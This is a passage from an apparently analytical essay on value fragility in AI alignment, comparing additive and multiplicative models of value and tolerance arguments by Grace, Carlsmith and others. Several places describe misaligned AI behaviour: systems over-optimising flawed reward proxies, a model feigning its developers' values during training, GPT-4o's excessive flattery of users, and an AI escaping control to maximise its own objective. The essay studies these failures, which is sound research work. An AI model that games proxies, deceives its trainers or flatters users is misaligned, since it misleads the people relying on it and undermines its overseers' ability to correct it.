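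*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns against concluding that every proxy turns harmful or that stronger optimisation always lowers true value. Much depends on where the errors are, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows by comparing two flawed proxies in a toy system with five possible outputs. The largest error in each proxy is 0.9. The first proxy overrates outputs that are poor but initially rare. As optimisation becomes stronger, true reward rises to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40, while a weaker optimiser with a limited family of options ends at 0.60. The second proxy overrates an output that is already common. True reward then declines from the start, and even with the weaker optimiser it falls to about 0.04 at one setting. Limiting an optimiser's options therefore protects against errors about initially rare outputs but not against errors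 about common ones.

### Any two value systems

In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) extends the fragility claim from human values to value systems in general. He calls value fragile if extreme optimisation usually turns small differences between value systems into important differences between the futures they produce. An AI might therefore find a future optimised by humans as worthless as we would find one optimised by the AI. Carlsmith separates fragility from the question of whether different agents would come to share the same values after enough reflection. Even if they mostly agreed, their remaining disagreements could still lead to very different worlds.

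In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith gives the best general argument he knows for the fragility of human value. Two similar value systems agree about familiar options, but extreme optimisation searches a far larger space, where their scores may no longer be correlated. If they aren't, the best outcome under one system is like a random outcome under the other, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to us.

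Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down. The additive bound describes a case where it can't break down completely. If two value systems differ only by one non-negative term that contributes little at the optimum, the best outcome for one is nearly the best for the other, however large the search. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's three minds differ from us in quite specific ways, so they may be weak evidence about small differences in general.

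Nothing obvious limits the argument to differences between humans and AIs, so it seems to apply between people as well. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future of repeated bliss or life in experience machines, so by Yudkowsky's standard they would be little better than paperclip maximisers. Two utilitarians with slightly different theories of the best kind of pleasure might each regard the other's ideal universe as a waste. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would create a far better future than a paperclip maximiser would, and that working out why might show which differences between humans and AIs matter.

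Carlsmith is also unsure whether future agents will optimise so intensely. The usual story assumes that they maximise a single function, care only about outcomes and always gain from more resources, and he regards each assumption as a substantial hypothesis. An agent might get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources, or it might have commitments that have nothing to do with reshaping the universe. He has not found a strong argument that dividing power among many agents would help if none of them has quite your values.

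How hard an optimiser must pursue its values before they lead to different behaviour from ours depends on how much the two sets of values differ. Even an optimiser that pursues paperclips only mildly produces very little that people care about. With similar values, such as honesty and a slightly warped idea of honesty, moderate optimisation may produce much the same behaviour, and only extreme optimisation would make it differ.

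When value is the product of three goods, it can fall steeply as an optimiser nears its highest possible score. Suppose the machine that maximises a × b stops before it has taken everything from C, and C keeps whatever is left of the nine units. If the machine stops at 80% of its highest possible score, true value is still 57% of its maximum. At 90%, true value is down to 31%, and at 99%, to only about 3%. Cross and colleagues therefore favour designs such as the quantiliser, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options instead of always taking the best one.

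## Tolerance arguments and what they assume about separability

An optimiser with a flawed objective does less harm if it stops short of its maximum. Developers could also try to make the flaws small. Tolerance arguments hold that nearly correct values would still produce a good future. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has made several such arguments.

### Forgetting a good and getting it slightly wrong

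In Yudkowsky's examples, a mind lacks boredom or concern for consciousness, as if somebody had tried to write down human values and forgotten one. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that such examples show only that value is "not resilient to having components of it moved to zero", which she thought an odd meaning for "fragile". Developers now train AI systems on large numbers of examples, and she expects this to produce smaller and subtler errors.

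Katja Grace compared values to faces. A face without a nose doesn't look like a typical human face, so by Yudkowsky's standard faces are fragile too. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but a network trained on photographs almost never does. Grace had looked at many computer-generated faces and found hardly any with odd anatomy, although one was made of neon green goo. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she imagined a genie that learns what you want by watching you have many good trips to a café, and so is unlikely to kill you to get you there faster.

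Grace also argues from the differences between people. Two people would probably still disagree somewhat after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Human values therefore occupy a region of possible values, and an AI whose values fell inside it would be no worse, in expectation, than leaving the future to other people. Grace thinks this region sits within a larger one, where incentives can keep an agent's behavior acceptable, although the outer region is probably smaller for very capable AIs. She concluded that we need to know how close to human values an AI's values must be, and that nobody knows this.

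Grace saw two reasons why trained values might miss their target. A limited set of examples never determines a function exactly, though more data reduces the error. A system might also realise that it is in training and pretend to have the values its developers want, in which case its real values could be almost anything. If developers could prevent this pretence, Grace thought the remaining error might be very small. She also had trouble describing a slight error that would be catastrophic. She asked whether it would be enough for an AI to have a slightly different concept of justice, or to value satisfaction a little too much relative to joy.

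Yudkowsky has made claims about slight errors as well as omissions. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that the value of the resulting future falls off rapidly if we start to mutate the 1,000-byte definition of happiness. But we again can't tell from a byte count whether a good has been deleted or slightly distorted.

### The most face-like image

Nate Soares, of MIRI, replied that he would take notice when the image a system rates as most face-like looks human. The faces in Grace's example came from two networks trained together, a generator that turns random numbers into images and a discriminator that estimates whether an image is a real photograph. A random image from the generator usually looks like an ordinary person, but the image that the discriminator would rate highest out of all possible images might well be grotesque. Researchers who search for the image that most strongly activates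 part of an image-recognition network often get noise and unnatural patterns.

An AI that maximised a learned measure of value would search in this way. It might choose a bizarre future that its measure wrongly rated highest, like the narrow spike in Cross and colleagues' model. Additivity would again not protect against this error.

Grace's defenders pointed out that nobody uses face generators this way. When the Hear This Idea interviewers raised the objection, Grace said she was somewhat confused by it, since people would presumably choose the system whose results they liked. She agreed that it would be concerning if a system escaped human control and began maximising for itself.

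Developers can also combine the two networks, so that the search favours images that score highly and are typical of the training data. This works for faces because a good picture of a face is usually a typical one. It may work less well for futures, because an excellent future could be very unlike anything people have experienced. Keeping an AI close to familiar outcomes would protect us from its errors but might also rule out much of what we hope to gain.

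### Distance and sensitivity

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that "close" has no fixed meaning. Two sets of values that seem similar to people could be far apart in a network's representation, and vice versa.

Which of two machines is closer to the correct weights can depend on how we measure distance. Suppose a hundred goods share a fixed budget, and each should have 1% of the weight. The first machine ignores a single good. The second gives half of the goods 10% too much weight and the other half 10% too little. If we square the errors in the weights, add them up and take the square root, both machines are 0.01 away from the correct weights. If we add up the sizes of the errors instead, the first machine is ten times closer than the second. If we look only at the largest percentage error, the first machine is ten times further away.

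The table shows how much of the best possible value each machine achieves under three rules. Each machine uses the correct rule with its own weights, which are exponents in the geometric mean and the product.

| Error | Sum of square roots | Geometric mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 goods ignored | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Every weight wrong by 10% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 60% |

Under the sum of square roots, the omission and the distortion reduce value by the same amount, so a single measure of distance works well. Under the other rules, the omission destroys all value, while the distortion reduces it by 0.5% or 40%, depending on the rule. Someone who says that an AI's values are "99% right" needs to specify what kind of error makes up the remaining 1%.

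Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thought that people were arguing about fragility without a definite question. He defined fragility as how much the value of the outcome changes when we change the goals of those who shape the future in a given way, under given dynamics. The dynamics are everything that leads from goals to outcomes. The same flawed objective might be ruinous in a maximiser but fairly harmless in a quantiliser. Two people who agree on what is good could therefore disagree about fragility because one expects a single AI to take over suddenly and the other expects many AIs that people can correct.

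Wentworth preferred to leave out most of the dynamics and ask which changes to a value function leave its best reachable world nearly the best by the original standard. As a rough model, he suggested measuring how sharply value curves downwards around the best world. An error of a given size loses little value if it moves the world in a direction where the curve is nearly flat, and more if the curve is steep.

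In the table's example, if every weight is wrong by a fraction ε, half of them too high and half too low, the geometric mean keeps

√(1 − ε²)

of its best value, which is about 1 − ε²/2 when ε is small. Doubling a small error roughly quadruples the loss. The product of n goods keeps (1 − ε²)^(n/2), so its value falls about n times as steeply near the best outcome. With a hundred goods and errors of 20%, the geometric mean keeps 98% of its value and the product only 13%.

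### What different tolerance arguments need

Tolerance arguments make different assumptions about value, and some make none about how goods combine.

| Argument | What it needs | If value is a product |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has most of our values, so most value survives | Value is nearly additive | Fails |
| The AI has all our values, slightly wrong, so little is lost | Value changes smoothly and does not fall too steeply | Holds if there are few factors |
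| The AI's values are as close to mine as other people's are, so it is no worse than they are | Other people's futures as the standard of comparison | Can still hold |
| People will correct the errors in time | Correction that outpaces the AI's growing influence | Can still hold if no loss is permanent |

The argument that having most of our values is enough assumes that each good contributes a separate share of the total value. The additive bound supports this argument if value is a sum and no missing good has a large weight, but no similar bound holds if value is a product.

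The argument from slight errors assumes only that value is smooth, meaning that a small change in any good never causes a sudden large change in value. A strict threshold violates this assumption. If novelty must reach 0.9 for anything else to count, a future at 0.91 may be excellent and one at 0.89 worthless. But a product is smooth, and so is a weighted sum whose terms contain no jumps. Someone can therefore accept that consciousness and novelty are both necessary and still believe that an AI with slightly wrong values would create a very good future.

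Grace's argument about the range of human values is comparative, so it can show that an AI would be no worse than other people without showing that either would do well. Grace acknowledged that we might still lose a great deal compared with a future shaped by our own values. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that a mostly great future is hard to reach, we should prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to many futures that seem wonderful, even if those were guaranteed. An AI with typical human values might then give us one of those futures and still lose a large share of the possible value.

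People's values may also differ more than they appear to. Carlsmith cites the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, then some go to opposite ends of the map. Moral theories likewise agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but each might recommend a very different universe to someone with the power to create it. Whether the range of human values is a safe target therefore depends on how far the future moves beyond the familiar cases where moral theories agree.

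The argument from correction was prominent in Grace's earlier work. In 2019 she observed that the world is already full of people, companies and political processes whose aims differ from broad human values, and that laws and social pressure keep much of this in check. If AI gains influence gradually, much depends on whether people can correct its values faster than it takes over decisions. This question of speed arises whether goods add or multiply, but late correction does more harm when goods are complements, because errors in several goods compound.

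### The price of many small errors

Smoothness guarantees that small enough errors reduce value only slightly, but the more factors there are, the smaller the errors must be. The table shows the value of a future in which every good falls short by the same amount.

| Level of every good | Average | Product of 10 goods | Product of 100 goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
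| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |

When the shortfalls are very small, a product loses roughly their total, so ten shortfalls of 1% reduce it by about 10%. To keep 90% of a hundred-factor product, each good has to reach about 0.999 if all are at the same level. If every good is at 0.95, the average is still 0.95, but the product of a hundred factors falls to about 0.006, even though no good is missing or scarce.

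These figures describe shortfalls in the outcome, which may be much smaller than the errors in an AI's objective. If an AI gives some goods too much weight and others too little, the first group receives extra resources, which makes up for part of the loss. In a ten-factor product, getting every weight wrong by 10%, some too high and some too low, leaves 95% of the best possible value, while a 5% shortfall in every good leaves only 60%.

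The result also depends on how finely we divide the goods, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's model, so we can't apply an error rate measured for broad goods such as friendship to every item on a much longer list. If we use the geometric mean instead of the raw product, we get the same answer as with the average in every row of the table.

### Does Grace assume that value is additive?

Grace's arguments mostly don't depend on value being nearly a sum. Her face example is a case of complements, since good eyes and a good mouth don't make up for a missing nose. She argues that training is unlikely to leave out the nose, which is a claim about the errors AI systems make. If she is right, her conclusion needs smoothness and a moderate number of factors.

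Grace's most optimistic scenario does need more than smoothness. In it, a large region around her own values is "also pretty good", and an AI that lands there creates a world about as good as the best possible utopia. A product of ten factors could have such a region, but with a hundred factors and the raw product as the measure of value, the region might be too small for training to hit. Grace doesn't discuss the number of factors or how to measure value, so her argument doesn't rule this out.

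Her example of satisfaction and joy also tacitly assumes that the AI has learned how the two goods combine. Suppose they compete for resources, and true value is their geometric mean, √(s × j). An AI that maximises s^0.51 × j^0.49 will spend 51% of its resources on satisfaction and keep 99.98% of the best possible value. An AI that maximises 0.51s + 0.49j will spend everything on satisfaction, and true value will be zero. Both AIs slightly overvalue satisfaction, but only the first has learned that value requires both goods.

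If true value were instead ½s + ½j, the AI that produced only satisfaction would lose nothing. So a small error in the weights is harmless if value is a sum, or if the AI has learned both how goods combine and how much each one matters. Grace could reply that training should teach an AI both. Whether training would do so depends partly on how easily we can tell a sum from a product in ordinary examples.

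### When a sum passes for a product

Decision analysts have long known that additive models can predict well even when their weights are imprecise. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that rough or even equal weights often predict outcomes nearly as well as the best-fitting weights, provided the model includes the right variables and each counts in the right direction.

Suppose value is a weighted sum of ten attributes that vary independently and by similar amounts, with weights in the proportions 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. A score that weights all ten equally has a correlation of 0.89 with the true score, where 1 is perfect agreement. A score that uses the exact weights but omits the most important attribute has a correlation of 0.86. So even though value is a sum here, omitting that attribute is slightly worse than ignoring the differences in weight.

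An additive model can also do well when the true value is a product of its factors. The next table gives the correlation between the product and the sum of several independent factors, which are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1 in one row and between 0 and 1 in the other.

| Range of every factor | 2 factors | 5 factors | 10 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

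When every good is plentiful, a model that adds goods together is almost indistinguishable from one that multiplies them. That is reassuring for someone choosing among ordinary options, such as jobs or medical treatments. But it is worrying if the model is used to set the goals of a powerful optimiser, because testing it on examples where every good is plentiful would show little about how it treats a missing one.

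Suppose value is the product of ten goods, each with a maximum level of 1, and there are enough resources for a total of nine units. The best plan gives each good 0.9, for a value of 0.35. A machine whose learned objective is a weighted sum of the goods, accurate for ordinary lives and with slightly unequal weights, will raise nine goods to their maximum and give nothing to the one with the lowest weight. This reduces true value to zero. The objective contains all ten goods and its weights may be nearly perfect, but a small error in the shape of the function leads to the complete loss of one good. Grace's face generator avoids this problem because it imitates whole faces instead of adding up scores for separate features.

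### What training might leave out

A network that learns to imitate examples can leave out different things from one that learns to score them. Every photograph of a face includes a nose, so a network that imitates photographs will draw noses. But if a network learns from comparisons between faces, nothing in its training leads it to give noses any weight, because a feature that every face has can't explain why people prefer one face to another.

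Consciousness and novelty might be like noses in this respect. When people compare two answers, two policies or two ordinary lives, somebody is conscious in every case, and nobody's life consists of a single repeated moment. Such comparisons could teach a system a great deal about kindness and comfort but almost nothing about how bad it would be to lose consciousness altogether. A system that also learns from books would encounter discussions of zombies and experience machines, but it might give them little weight when choosing what to do.

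Developers of language models often use reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of several answers people will prefer. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, tested what happens when a system is optimised heavily to score well on one. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate its scores. As they optimised answers for a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Nobody had deliberately left anything out of the smaller models, so imperfect learning was enough to make further optimisation harmful. But the large model gave only a single overall score, so the experiment couldn't show whether the smaller ones had missed a whole dimension of quality or were slightly wrong about several.

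A failure at OpenAI in April 2025 looks more like a distortion. The company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, because it had become excessively flattering. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model hadn't lost all concern for accuracy or usefulness, but approval had gained too much influence. Users noticed the change within days and OpenAI reversed it, which fits Grace's argument from correction. Correction was easy because the model could not resist it and users could see the damage.

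A system can also understand human values without acting on them. It might predict people's judgments about fairness almost perfectly and use those predictions only to win their approval. In the Hear This Idea interview, Grace agreed that getting a system to share our values is a further problem, though she doubted some of the usual stories about how a system would come to deceive its trainers. A system's accurate knowledge of human values is therefore only indirect evidence that its objective is close to them, whether those values add or multiply.
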